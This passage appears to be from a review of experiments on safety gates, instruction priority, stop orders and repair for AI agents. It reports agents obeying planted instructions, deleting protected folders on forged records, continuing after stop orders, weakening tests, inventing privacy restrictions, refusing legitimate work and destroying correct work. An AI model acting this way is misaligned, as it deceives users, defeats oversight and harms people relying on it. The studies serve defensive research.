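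To judge such rules, researchers need test data that record the relevant history. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through MonPoly, an existing program that checks sequences of events against logical rules. They wrote five general rules, each requiring prior approval for one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying money, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

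The rules flagged 70% of the AgentDojo runs in which the agent carried out an instruction planted in material it had read (1,354 of 1,931), but also 29% of ordinary runs (36 of 123). In about half of the 1,931 runs, a rule fired before the final harmful action, early enough to act as a warning. In another 18%, a rule fired only at that action.

Most of the false alarms occur because the AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so nobody can approve anything later. A rule that requires approval for payments therefore flags every payment and works no better than a list of forbidden action types. A second rule flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in the account's earlier records. This reduced false alarms in the banking tasks from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, but detection also fell from 79% to 70%. The percentages are rough because there were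 only 25 ordinary banking runs, but pooled results from many models also showed fewer false alarms.

Customer-service records from τ-bench, the predecessor of the airline test, contain much more of the missing history. In 52.5% of those runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. But the records don't show which runs contained an attack, so they can't be used to measure detection. An office that wants its gate to enforce rules about approval also needs a reliable record of who approved what.

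Agents that write computer commands pose a different problem, because the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system. It observes which files the command reads and writes and where the command tries to send data, and it keeps the results only if the rules allow them. If an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then runs the same upload command again, Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second.

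The team wrote its rules in a language that supports machine-checked proofs and proved, for example, that no sequence of allowed actions can send data labelled secret beyond the local network. The proof assumes that Tether correctly identified what each command did.

In tests on recorded programming and system-administration runs, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's gate, which relies on a language model's judgement, caught 91.6% of the same harmful runs and flagged 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given Tether's rules in writing, Claude Code's gate caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and flagged 3.5% of the harmless ones, a lower false-alarm rate than Tether's.

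Tether's perfect detection rate comes only from runs in which it could trace every action and model its effects, which excludes harm that lies purely in the meaning of a text. Some of its false alarms occur because it judges by file access alone. A search across a whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read those secrets and blocks what the agent does next.

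### Gates that predict consequences

If no exact rule is available, a gate can use a language model to predict an action's likely consequences. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared three setups. In the first, the agent received no predictions. In the second, it could request a prediction and was free to ignore it. In the third, a gate blocked actions that the predictor rated too risky, gave the agent the reason, and checked each revised proposal.

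Four models worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. In the main tests, the same model served as both agent and predictor. The table gives the results for the digital tasks, on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when the agent exceeds its permitted limits on using tools, reading resources or passing on information.

| Agent model | Safety: none / advice / binding | Task completion: none / advice / binding |
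|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 |

The binding check raised every model's safety score by 3 to 10 points. It lowered GLM's task completion by 8 points but did not lower Gemini's. Advice lowered the safety of two models and raised that of the other two.

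Results on the household tasks were less favourable. The most useful measure there is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and the test could confirm it had done so safely. The binding check raised this share from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it from 28% to 21% for GLM and slightly for the other two models.

Zhao and colleagues report no margins of error, and one of their results suggests that the margins are wide. On household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's share of safe completions was 27.5% without the option to ask for a prediction and 22.0% with it, even though the model never asked for one. Either chance or the mere presence of the option caused that difference, so other differences of a few points deserve little weight. The finding that advice made Qwen less safe on digital tasks seems more reliable, because it recurred with two other models as predictors.

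Advice helped the agents little, partly because they used it badly. On the digital tasks, they asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate at which these changes made an unsafe action safe never exceeded 20%. Some agents also took a favourable prediction as confirmation of their existing plans. One had prepared a compliance report, received a predicted risk of zero, and filed the report at once. The test then recorded a breach of its access rules.

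The predictors were not very reliable either. When the team tested them separately on recorded runs, several missed many more risks when they had to assess more than the current action. Their overall accuracy could still be high because most actions were harmless.

### Why the binding check made agents safer

To test whether agents used the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment in which they removed the explanation, garbled it, or replaced it with filler or irrelevant text. The gate still received the original verdict on whether the action was too risky.

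When irrelevant text replaced the explanations, Qwen's safety score was 88.6, slightly above the 85.1 it had with proper explanations, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The team concludes that agents don't faithfully use predictions, but the test shows only that blocking can improve safety without a useful explanation. It doesn't show that the prediction was irrelevant, because the verdict still controlled the gate. The explanation seems to have helped Qwen find an acceptable way to finish the task. It may also matter for safety, since Gemini's safety score fell when the explanation was missing, irrelevant or garbled.

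In the fifth version, the team also reversed the verdict, so that the gate blocked actions the predictor considered safe and allowed those it considered risky. Qwen's safety score rose to 90.1, higher than with correct predictions, while its task completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for task completion. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so a reversed gate stops most of the agent's work, and an agent that does little breaks few rules. A comparison based only on safety scores would therefore favor the deliberately reversed gate.

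The team also replaced the prediction with a trial of the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. For Gemini, this raised safety from 72.2 to 82.4 without lowering task completion. Qwen and GLM were no safer with the trial than with ordinary predictions. A trial shows only what the proposed action does, and a later action can still break a rule.

### Rules given as advice

Advice helped more in *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027). The system adds instructions to what a programming agent reads before it acts, but it doesn't intercept actions, so it is not a gate. Dai and Wang derived 15 rules from 461 recorded failures. Under one rule, an agent fixing a bug exposed by a failing test should repair the program and run the test again, and must not change the test to make it pass unless that is part of the task.

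Claude Code, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each of 100 other tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained one step meant to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Reviewers looked for abnormal behaviour, which included changing unrelated files, weakening tests and claiming success without evidence. They found it in 207 of 300 runs without the rules and 80 of 300 with them.

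Counted by task, the agent behaved abnormally only without the rules in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, in both conditions in 33 and in neither in 23. The reviewers also judged what the rules had changed in each of the 300 runs that used them:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prevented abnormal behaviour at no cost to legitimate work | 100 |
| Prevented abnormal behaviour but lost some legitimate work | 29 |
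| No effect | 139 |
| Only lost legitimate work | 25 |
| Only caused new abnormal behaviour | 6 |
| Caused new abnormal behaviour and lost legitimate work | 1 |

The rules therefore improved safety in 129 runs, worsened it in 7 and lost legitimate work in 55. These totals overlap because 29 runs both became safer and lost legitimate work. The paper's headline figure of 32 adverse effects excludes those 29 runs. The net safety gain of 122 runs roughly matches the fall of 127 in runs with abnormal behaviour, which the reviewers counted separately.

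Fully successful runs rose only from 65 to 105. A run counted as fully successful if the agent avoided abnormal behaviour, handled the troublesome step correctly and finished all the remaining legitimate work. With the rules, the agent often gave up too early, refusing or abandoning legitimate work in 58 runs, compared with none without the rules.

These experiments are not enough to show that written rules work better than predictions. Dai and Wang's agent received specific instructions based on earlier failures, whereas Zhao and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves when to ask for a forecast. Dai and Wang's test tasks also came from the same collection as those earlier failures, and each contained a problem of the kind the rules address. On ordinary work, the rules would have fewer problems to prevent but might cause just as many mistaken refusals. All the tasks used one code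 repository, and the reviewers could see which runs had the rules, which may have influenced their judgements.

### What agents do after a block

Blocking an action is most useful when the agent can switch to an acceptable alternative, as it often could in the airline test. In one airline task, however, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

An agent may also retry a blocked action after failing to make it safe. In one of Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch the strip off. The simulation did not allow that, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety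 check and the task.

Ray measured the effect of blocking over whole tasks by rerunning AgentDojo with gates in place. The agent, a small model with 7 billion parameters, ran 949 episodes under each condition.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls gated | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Planted instructions carried out | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| User tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

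The strict gate reduced successful attacks by about 90%, or 41 attacks, largely by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. The agent also completed about 70 fewer user tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the attacks would have done. The lighter gate preserved nearly all the agent's usefulness, but its smaller reduction in attacks could be due to chance.

In a separate experiment, Ray ran 389 episodes in matched pairs, once with each gate and once without. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and 5 only in the gated one. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking can lead an agent into failures it would otherwise have avoided. This is plausible, since an agent that cannot carry out its first plan has to try another. But if an agent's behaviour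 varies by chance between runs, some attacks would succeed in only one run of a pair even if the gate had no influence. The near-even split for the lighter gate looks much like this chance variation. A second ungated run of each episode would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Choosing between gates

The airline result is the best case for exact gates, and it depended on three conditions: the policy could be checked against the database, the booking software didn't enforce it, and the agent broke it often enough to matter. Even a correct gate is of little use if the agent rarely breaks the policy. In another public test, where faulty calls usually produced an error message, Reddy and colleagues' gate never intervened in 200 tasks. In the airline test, their gates raised success by 30 points on eight tasks selected for frequent policy violations but by only 12 on the full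 set, so the larger figure would have led a buyer to expect too much.

Exact gates require no extra model calls, but rules that depend on judgement can make an agent more expensive to run. Dai and Wang's written rules raised the average cost of a run by 2.5%. The binding predictions of Zhao and colleagues used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) as no prediction on digital tasks, and about 3.2 times as many on household tasks. For Gemini on the digital tasks, these predictions improved safety by fewer than 3 points and left task completion unchanged. A report that gave only safety and task completion would hide the added expense, and a buyer might do better to spend the money on human review of the riskiest actions.

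Reporting safety and task completion as separate averages can still hide a loss, because an agent might complete some tasks unsafely and fail others safely, yet score respectably on both. The household tests avoid this by counting runs that are both safe and complete, as does Dai and Wang's measure of full success. On these combined measures, the binding predictions helped one of the four household agents, and the written rules helped the programming agent even though it often refused.

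### Refusals that no rule required

These measurements are harder to interpret if agents give false reasons for failing. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) examined what agents tell users when a tool fails silently. The experiment had no gate. Four models from 2024 answered routine requests, such as looking up a customer's profile, using twelve simulated office tools that returned empty, incomplete or malformed data but reported success.

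With neutral instructions, the agents reported a technical problem in 43% of 396 usable runs. In the other 57%, they treated the faulty data as a real result, for example by telling the user that no profile existed. Some of these cases are debatable, because an empty list can also mean that no records exist. In one run, the agent invented a restriction to explain the failure.

Singh then told the agents to put privacy and data security first and not to share restricted information, a common kind of safety instruction. The agents invented restrictions in 15 of 380 runs (about 4%), up from 1 of 396 without the instruction. Nine of the 15 involved medical records. One agent, asked for a patient's allergies, replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from opening the record. No such protocol existed, and the agent had no usable data because the tool had failed. A language model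 sorted the answers into categories, and in a blind check a person agreed with 15 of its 16 findings of invented restrictions.

An invented restriction is much rarer than a false result, but when one occurs, the user may stop asking, the tool stays broken, and anyone who counts refusals as a sign of safety will record the failure as a success. Singh suggests searching for answers that mention privacy or policy after a tool has returned unusable data. On the runs with neutral instructions, this search raised no false alarms but missed the one real case, because the agent had described its supposed limits in other words.

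A gate outside the model can log every action it blocks and the rule it applied, so an operator can check the agent's explanation against the log. If the agent tells a user that policy prevented a lookup but the log contains no block, the operator should check whether the tool is working.

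## Experiments on models that settle conflicting instructions themselves

A gate outside the model can log what it blocks, but many conflicts never reach a gate because the model settles them itself. The office assistant reads its developer's rules, the manager's requests, notes in its memory and suppliers' emails as one stream of text. If the rules forbid changing a supplier's bank details and someone requests that change by email, the model decides which instruction to follow, so it is both the arbitration mechanism and the main system.

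### A trained order of priority

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The system prompt, where a developer writes standing rules, outranks the user's messages, which outrank text returned by tools. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published rules for its models distinguish five levels of authority.

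*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why it is hard to train models to follow the ranking: a model may break a rule because it was unable to follow it, some conflicts are subtle, and a model can learn to refuse too much. Using a training set designed around these problems, the team at OpenAI raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%.

Scores vary much more across the industry. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts for the security company HiddenLayer. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% for Qwen 3 235B to 97.8% for GPT 5.4. On average, models followed the system prompt over the user in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user's request over text from a tool in only 69.6%. They passed about 97% of similar tasks without a conflict, so most of the failures come from the conflicts.

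The type of instruction also mattered. When text from a tool conflicted with the user's request, models kept to limits on disclosing information 80% of the time and to limits on permitted actions 78% of the time, but they resisted instructions to misreport what the tool had returned only 45% of the time. The office assistant might therefore refuse an instruction in an email to pay an invoice, yet still give the manager a false total from the same email, which the manager might then pay.

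A detailed warning about untrusted text raised the average score on tool conflicts from 63% to 76%. Grok 4.20's score rose from 31% to 89%, but Qwen 3's stayed near 5%, so a developer would have to test such a warning on each model.

Zhang and colleagues tested finer rankings, because an agent may take instructions from several people, files and other agents. They gave each instruction a priority number, with up to 12 levels, and told the model that the instruction with the lower number takes precedence. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. This figure understates its accuracy on individual instructions, because an answer passes only if it satisfies every prevailing instruction. A model that handled each of six instructions correctly 90% of the time would pass 53% of tasks if its errors were independent.

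A second comparison kept the number of prevailing instructions fixed. Moving from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts lowered accuracy by 7 to 24 points in most models. Small changes to the priority numbers that kept their order also changed the result in at least 8% of tasks for five of six models, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. A short program could compare the numbers without ever making that mistake, whereas recognising that two instructions conflict requires judgement.

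Models that score such tests can make the same errors. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models often preferred answers that obeyed the user and violated the system prompt. McCauley and colleagues used a judge model for about 40% of their scenarios, but it matched all 300 human verdicts they checked it against.

### Instructions of equal rank

A priority order doesn't help when two conflicting instructions have the same rank. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposed roles at once, such as buyer and seller, with no rule for choosing between them. They used eight pairs of roles and 20 tasks for each pair. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models recognised a conflict in 72% of answers. While doing the tasks, they stated the conflict in only 22% of answers, mentioned some tension in another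 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the direct question draws attention to the conflict and some tasks may let a model serve both roles reasonably well. Even so, the models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of answers. Another 30% were compromises, and 23% gave a separate answer for each role, which at least lets the reader see both positions.

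About a third of the compromises still leaned to one side. For the buyer and seller, 62% of them favoured the buyer. A seller who used such a model as a neutral go-between would be at a disadvantage and might never find out. Rewording the prompt changed the form of the answers much more than which side they favoured, so an office could reword its instructions until the answers looked balanced without removing the bias. Another language model scored the leanings, so small differences deserve little weight.

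### One experiment with three failure rates

Ranking instructions by source also requires knowing the source, and a note in an agent's memory can be falsely attributed to any author. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this with a file-management assistant and a simulated deletion tool. The assistant's memory contained a genuine instruction to preserve a folder and a false record of authority to delete files.

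The main experiment used 29 models and 50 versions of the false record, which gave 14,294 valid trials. The failure rate depends on which deletions count:

| What counts as a failure | Trials | Average rate across models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the protected folder by name | 164 | 1.2% | 0.5–2.1% |
| Deleting that folder or one that contains it | 1,823 | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
| Any deletion | 2,851 | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

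Leong fixed the first rule before collecting the data but chose the second after seeing them. That is normally a reason for suspicion, but the second rule better reflects what the files' owner would lose, because deleting a folder usually deletes everything inside it. None of the false records named a folder, so the models had to choose one, and they usually chose the folder that contained the protected one. In 62% of the cases counted only under the second rule, the model reported a deletion but also stated or implied that the protected folder was safe.

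The October revision of the study withdraws several claims from the August version, most notably that GPT-4.1-mini had detected the false record in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The detection score came from a keyword search, which also matched sentences denying that anything was wrong. When Leong repeated the test, the model deleted the files in all 150 trials, but the two models that judged its answers never agreed that it had detected a forgery. Leong also reran the test on ten models, telling them to examine the record first, and they expressed doubt in only 25 of 509 deletions. The study therefore no longer supports the idea that models commonly recognize a false order and obey it anyway.

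Leong also withdraws the claims that vendors had been notified, that the code and data were public, and that the experiments included more than 256,000 trials, a total the surviving records do not reproduce. The revision includes no data, so outsiders can't yet check its numbers.

Asking a model to examine the record before acting helped in many cases. In the repeated test, GPT-5.4 deleted the files in every trial without this request and in none with it, while GPT-4.1-mini deleted them in every trial either way. The request also led some models to treat harmless material as suspect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so with a neutral maintenance note in all 150 trials of the rerun.

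Under the same test conditions, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 16 of 74 trials on one backend version and in 1 of 126 on another, though both ran under the same model name. A developer who relies on the model to settle conflicting instructions would therefore have to keep testing it after release.

### What an outside check can settle

Leong also moved part of the decision out of the model. Each genuine record carried a code computed with a secret key, and a program checked the code before the model could read the record. The software running the agent issued a permit for a particular folder, and a second check compared each attempted deletion with the permit.

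In 1,350 trials in a closed test environment, the first check rejected all 750 forged, altered, reused or unsigned records. The second blocked all 83 attempts by the models to delete something outside the permitted folder. In 34 of those attempts, the path looked permitted but led elsewhere through a link, so a check that read only the text of the path would have allowed them. Leong presents these results as proof that the program works as designed, not as a measure of how well it would resist a determined attacker.

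In another set of trials, an intermediary with valid authorisation passed on a request to delete files inside the permitted folder. The model deleted files in 31 of 42 trials. These deletions did not trigger the checks, because the request came through an authorised channel and the deletion stayed within the permit.

The office would have the same problem if its mail program stored a supplier's reminder as a genuine record and the assistant's permit covered payments to that supplier. Both checks would pass, and the office would pay the invoice twice. An outside check can determine who may give an order and what it can cover, but not whether the order is wise. That requires a judgement about meaning, as does Ray's rule on personal data.

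Tight limits on who may give instructions can also block useful work. In a separate test by Leong, filtering requests by their source cut the attack success rate from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool.

### Safe rules in changed situations

An order or rule that was wise at the start of a task can become harmful before the task ends. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, gave 12 models multiple-choice safety dilemmas in two versions, the second with an update that made the previously safe choice harmful. When models answered the first version correctly, they kept that answer in the second version 32% of the time on average, compared with 15% for everyday questions that didn't involve safety.

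A high score on the first version of a dilemma did not predict whether a model would change its choice after an update. In dilemmas about scarce resources, all 12 models answered more than 90% of the first versions correctly, but the share of outdated choices they kept after the update ranged from 14% to 90%. The models rarely failed because they misread the update. In the 121 written explanations of failures that Choi and Kwon examined, ten of 11 models always acknowledged it. In about three-quarters of the explanations, the model ruled out the better action under any circumstances.

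Claude Sonnet 4.6 often rejected the update itself, treating it as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its 21 explanations, compared with 3% for nine other models. Choi and Kwon call this excessive suspicion, but they concede that distrusting an unverified update can be reasonable. In both of Leong's ten-model tests, the false record never led the same model to delete files. The same caution may explain both results, and training a model to accept updates more readily could make it easier to deceive. Authenticating updates outside the model would give it less reason to doubt genuine ones.

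Choi and Kwon also tested gates on 24 scenarios from operations work. In one, a process on a file server looks like a scheduled compression job, so logging it and waiting is sensible. Then a monitor shows that the process is rapidly overwriting files with what looks like encrypted data, and waiting becomes the harmful choice. Three gates that examined only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because an action like "log and wait" looks harmless by itself. A language model that also received the current state of the system caught all 24 and allowed all 24 correct interventions.

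That perfect score is an upper bound, since the judge received the same readings as the agent, and it comes from only 24 scenarios. A gate that can only block also couldn't stop the process even if it recognised the problem, because blocking the agent's decision to wait leaves the process running.

### Knowing when to stop

An agent can also carry on when it should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should complete one task, but a single change to the other makes it wrong to proceed. A pair counted only if the agent handled both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have completed and stopped correctly in 59% of the others.

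Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something irreversible. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In cases where the reason to stop emerged during the work and the agent failed to stop, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool's output 74% of the time.

Agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67% of pairs) and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted (28%). Liu and colleagues found that the kind of problem was a better predictor of a task's difficulty than whether the problem was visible before the agent started work.

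Telling agents that they may stop can help them stop when they should, but it can also make them stop when they should continue. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, told them that a justified stop counted as completing the task. This raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops from 23% to 79%, but lowered its rate of correct decisions to continue from 82% to 67%. Twelve of the 13 agents tested still stopped correctly less than half the time.

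AI agents can keep working after an explicit order to stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), 40 agents built on two OpenAI models were told to stop during a routine system check, and all of them finished the remaining steps. When the order appeared in the data they were reading, they did not acknowledge it, which is arguably what training on the instruction hierarchy teaches. When the order was in the prompt, they always acknowledged it but still carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash did stop in the same set-up, so this behaviour depends on the model.

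An operator who needs every stop order to work can have a program verify who sent the order and then cut off the agent's tools, without waiting for the model to obey. Someone still has to judge when the agent can be stopped without causing harm.

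## Experiments on repairing outputs, actions and rules

When stopping would cause harm, or the harm has already happened, blocking is not enough. An operator has to rewrite an answer, undo an action, add a rule or retrain the model. Each of these repairs can fail in its own way, and one based on a mistaken complaint can damage correct work.

### Rewriting an answer and revising a plan

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own tool for repairing text. The tool scores each answer on eight qualities, such as safety, privacy and transparency, and fails any answer whose overall score is below 7 out of 10. Of 4,276 answers from four language models, 426 failed. They tried to repair all of these in three ways, with up to three attempts each.

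| Method | Passed afterwards | Passed on the five qualities that rewriting can improve | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attempt without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises its answer, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Separate safety-tuned model rewrites it, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The separate model repaired nearly every answer but cut average usefulness by 22.3%, from 4.70 to 3.65. Usefulness did not fall when the original model revised its own answers, but that method left 169 answers below the threshold. Of those, 21 ended up worse than before (12.4% of the 169, or about 5% of all 426 answers). On the five qualities that rewriting can improve, feedback gained only 7 points over trying again without it.

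The same tool supplied the feedback on what to change and scored the repaired answers. The 96.9% figure therefore shows that rewriting meets the tool's criteria, but people might score the answers differently. Verma and colleagues recommend a study with human judges.

The team also tested repairs to an agent's plan before it acted, using 1,600 runs per condition. Without a guardrail, agents carried out an unsafe action in 10.6% of runs. A check before each action reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block reduced it to 7.1%. Agents completed 70% to 71% of tasks in all three conditions.

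The last improvement, from 7.7% to 7.1%, could easily be due to chance. Agents attempted only 31 revisions, so even if every revision had caused its task to fail, the completion rate would have fallen by only about 2 points. None of the 31 led to a different unsafe action, which is encouraging, but a sample that small would contain no such case about one time in twenty even if 9% of revisions normally led to one.

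### Steering towards a safe outcome

Revising a plan takes time that an agent may not have. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that is driving a car towards an obstacle and causes a crash by refusing to steer. Their guardrail adapts the safety filter to language-model agents. It predicts whether a proposed action will lead to harm later and, if so, replaces it with a safer one.

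Designers define failure by its consequences instead of by the agent's words. For a shopping assistant, failure could mean that the user's bank balance falls below the monthly cost of living. If ℓ(s) is the distance from failure in state *s*, the guardrail tries to estimate

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(s)).

V is the margin at the worst future moment, assuming the assistant does everything it can to avoid failure. The recoverable set consists of the states where V is zero or more.

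Suppose the user has €1,500, needs €1,200 to live on and must pay a €100 bill before any more money arrives. A €250 purchase would leave €1,250 today but only €1,150 after the bill. The best achievable margin after the purchase is therefore −€50, so the guardrail should replace the purchase with something cheaper, even though the purchase would break no limit today.

Nobody can calculate V exactly for an assistant that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model to estimate it. The model tries actions in a simulation and learns from how close the results come to failure. It then judges the agent's proposals and supplies the replacements. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, this guardrail recognised danger more accurately than guardrails trained on labelled text, without reducing task performance. The Simplex architecture's guarantee doesn't apply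 here because the recoverable set is a learned estimate. For example, if the simulation contained no unexpected bills, training would not teach the model to leave money for them.

In activation steering, an operator adds numbers to a model's activations, the intermediate values from which it computes an answer, to make some kinds of answer more likely. The technique does not check whether the resulting action is safe, so an agent that can move money would still need a gate.

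### Undoing work that was correct

An agent may also "repair" something that a colleague has wrongly blamed for a fault. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built 365 tasks around such false accusations in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. In one, an infrastructure manager blames a fault on a website's approved security certificate. The agent can find the record of the approval, but it can't access the certificate provider's dashboard, which has the only evidence that could settle the complaint. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the current one would disable the site's secure connection. The agent should leave the certificate in place and ask for the missing evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged these constraints but removed the certificate.

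In each run, Mao and colleagues measured whether the agent accepted the blame, whether it used the evidence in favour of its work, and how much harm it caused. A language model judged the first two from the record, and its judgements matched those of human experts in 85% and 88% of the runs the experts checked. A program measured harm by replaying a fixed set of events on whatever the agent left behind and calculating the share that failed. For the certificate, it attempted 60 secure connections, which all succeed with the approved certificate and all fail without it. The over-correction rate is the share of runs in which the agent caused any harm.

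Across 14 models running in Claude Code, this rate ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Accepting blame did not reliably predict damage. Kimi-K3 and Hy3 each accepted blame in 17% of runs, but Kimi-K3 damaged the work in 23% and Hy3 in 31%. In more than half of the runs where Claude Opus 5 did damage, it had first cited the evidence that its work was correct. Damage also varied with the software around the model. Grok-4.5 did damage in 27% of runs in Claude Code and 43% in OpenCode, another programming agent.

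The team then tested three safeguards on two models, each running in four different agent programs:

| Safeguard | Agent accepted the blame | Agent damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Written rule about evidence | 17.3% | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23.1% | 11.9% |
| Same gate, active only after warning signs | 18.5% | 10.8% |

The written rule requires the agent to find new, checkable evidence in its workspace before it reverses verified work. The rule applies while the agent is deciding whom to believe, which may be why it reduced acceptance of blame the most, but it leaves every tool available. The gate acts after that decision and withholds a destructive action until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms the request a second time. It can therefore prevent damage even if the agent has already accepted the blame. The last version of the gate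 switches on only when the recent record looks like a false confession or a failure to consider the evidence.

Every accusation in these tests was false, so a gate that blocked all reversals would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how often the safeguards would stop an agent from correcting a real mistake. The written rule seems especially likely to do this, because it accepts only evidence from the workspace, and the proof of a real mistake may also be in a system the agent can't open. The gate lets a user confirm the change instead, which helps when the accusation is true, but a manager who believes a false accusation may confirm the change too.

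### Repairing an incident and preventing the next one

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for harm after an agent acts and then guides the agent through a repair. In one simulated household task, an agent pours a mug of coffee over a television that is on. Under a rule written in ordinary language, this counts as an incident, and the agent has to switch the television off and clean up the spill. The system ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule to block similar plans in future.

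When agents had to work out their own repairs instead of following the prepared instructions, their success rate fell from 92% to 81% in household tasks and from 98% to 77% in browser tasks, and the repairs took about 30% longer. But instructions can't help if the damage is permanent. In 18 of 25 categories of programming incident, including posting sensitive files online, the team considered repair impossible and could only try to prevent the incident from happening again.

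To test prevention, Xiao and colleagues ran the same sets of risky tasks three times, adding or refining rules after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 in the 100 programming tasks, and from 67 to 5 to 2 in the 100 household tasks. The programming agent needed only nine rules, so a typical rule must have covered several incidents.

Because the tasks were the same each time, these results don't show how well the rules work on new ones. All the tasks were also risky, so a rule that blocked every plan would have eliminated incidents just as well. In a separate test of 85 safe tasks, the system never mistook one for an incident, but this measured its detection of harm and doesn't show how many safe plans the new rules would block. Checking for incidents made the safe household tasks take 44% longer.

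### Learning from users' reports

An office can also use staff reports of its gate's mistakes to improve the gate. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns such reports into written rules without retraining the gate's model. One broad rule, for instance, allows people in confidential roles to share information that is already public. If reports about similar cases conflict, the method adds narrower rules for those cases.

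A single report could be wrong, so the method considers how much evidence supports each broad rule. If *s* reports support a rule and *c* contradict it, the method represents the rule's unknown accuracy by a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) probability distribution. It then uses a low point on that distribution as its confidence in the rule. For a rule that no report contradicts, the point with probability δ below it is

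δ^(1/(s+1)).

If δ is 5%, for example, a rule with one supporting report gets a confidence of 22%, and a rule with twenty gets 87%. A simple percentage of correct cases would give both rules 100%. The gate uses a broad rule only when the rule's confidence exceeds a threshold, and designers can set different thresholds for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them.

Kim and colleagues measured performance with an F1 score, which reflects both misses and false blocks and is 1 for a perfect gate. In simulated use on three public test sets, the method raised a small model's average score from 0.818 to 0.962. When a fifth of the reports were wrong, the score was still 0.917, compared with 0.854 if the gate used broad rules without the confidence test. The confidence test mainly protects against wrong reports. With accurate reports, removing it lowered the score only to 0.959, while removing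 the narrower rules lowered it to 0.931.

In the simulation, the method received corrections for every kind of error it made. A real office would probably hear more about false blocks, because people complain when the gate stops their payments but can't report duplicate payments they haven't noticed. Rules learned from such reports could gradually make the gate too permissive. The wrong reports in the simulation were also random, whereas a manager who misunderstands the policy might report the same "error" many times and so raise the method's confidence in a bad rule.

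### Patches that make an agent worse

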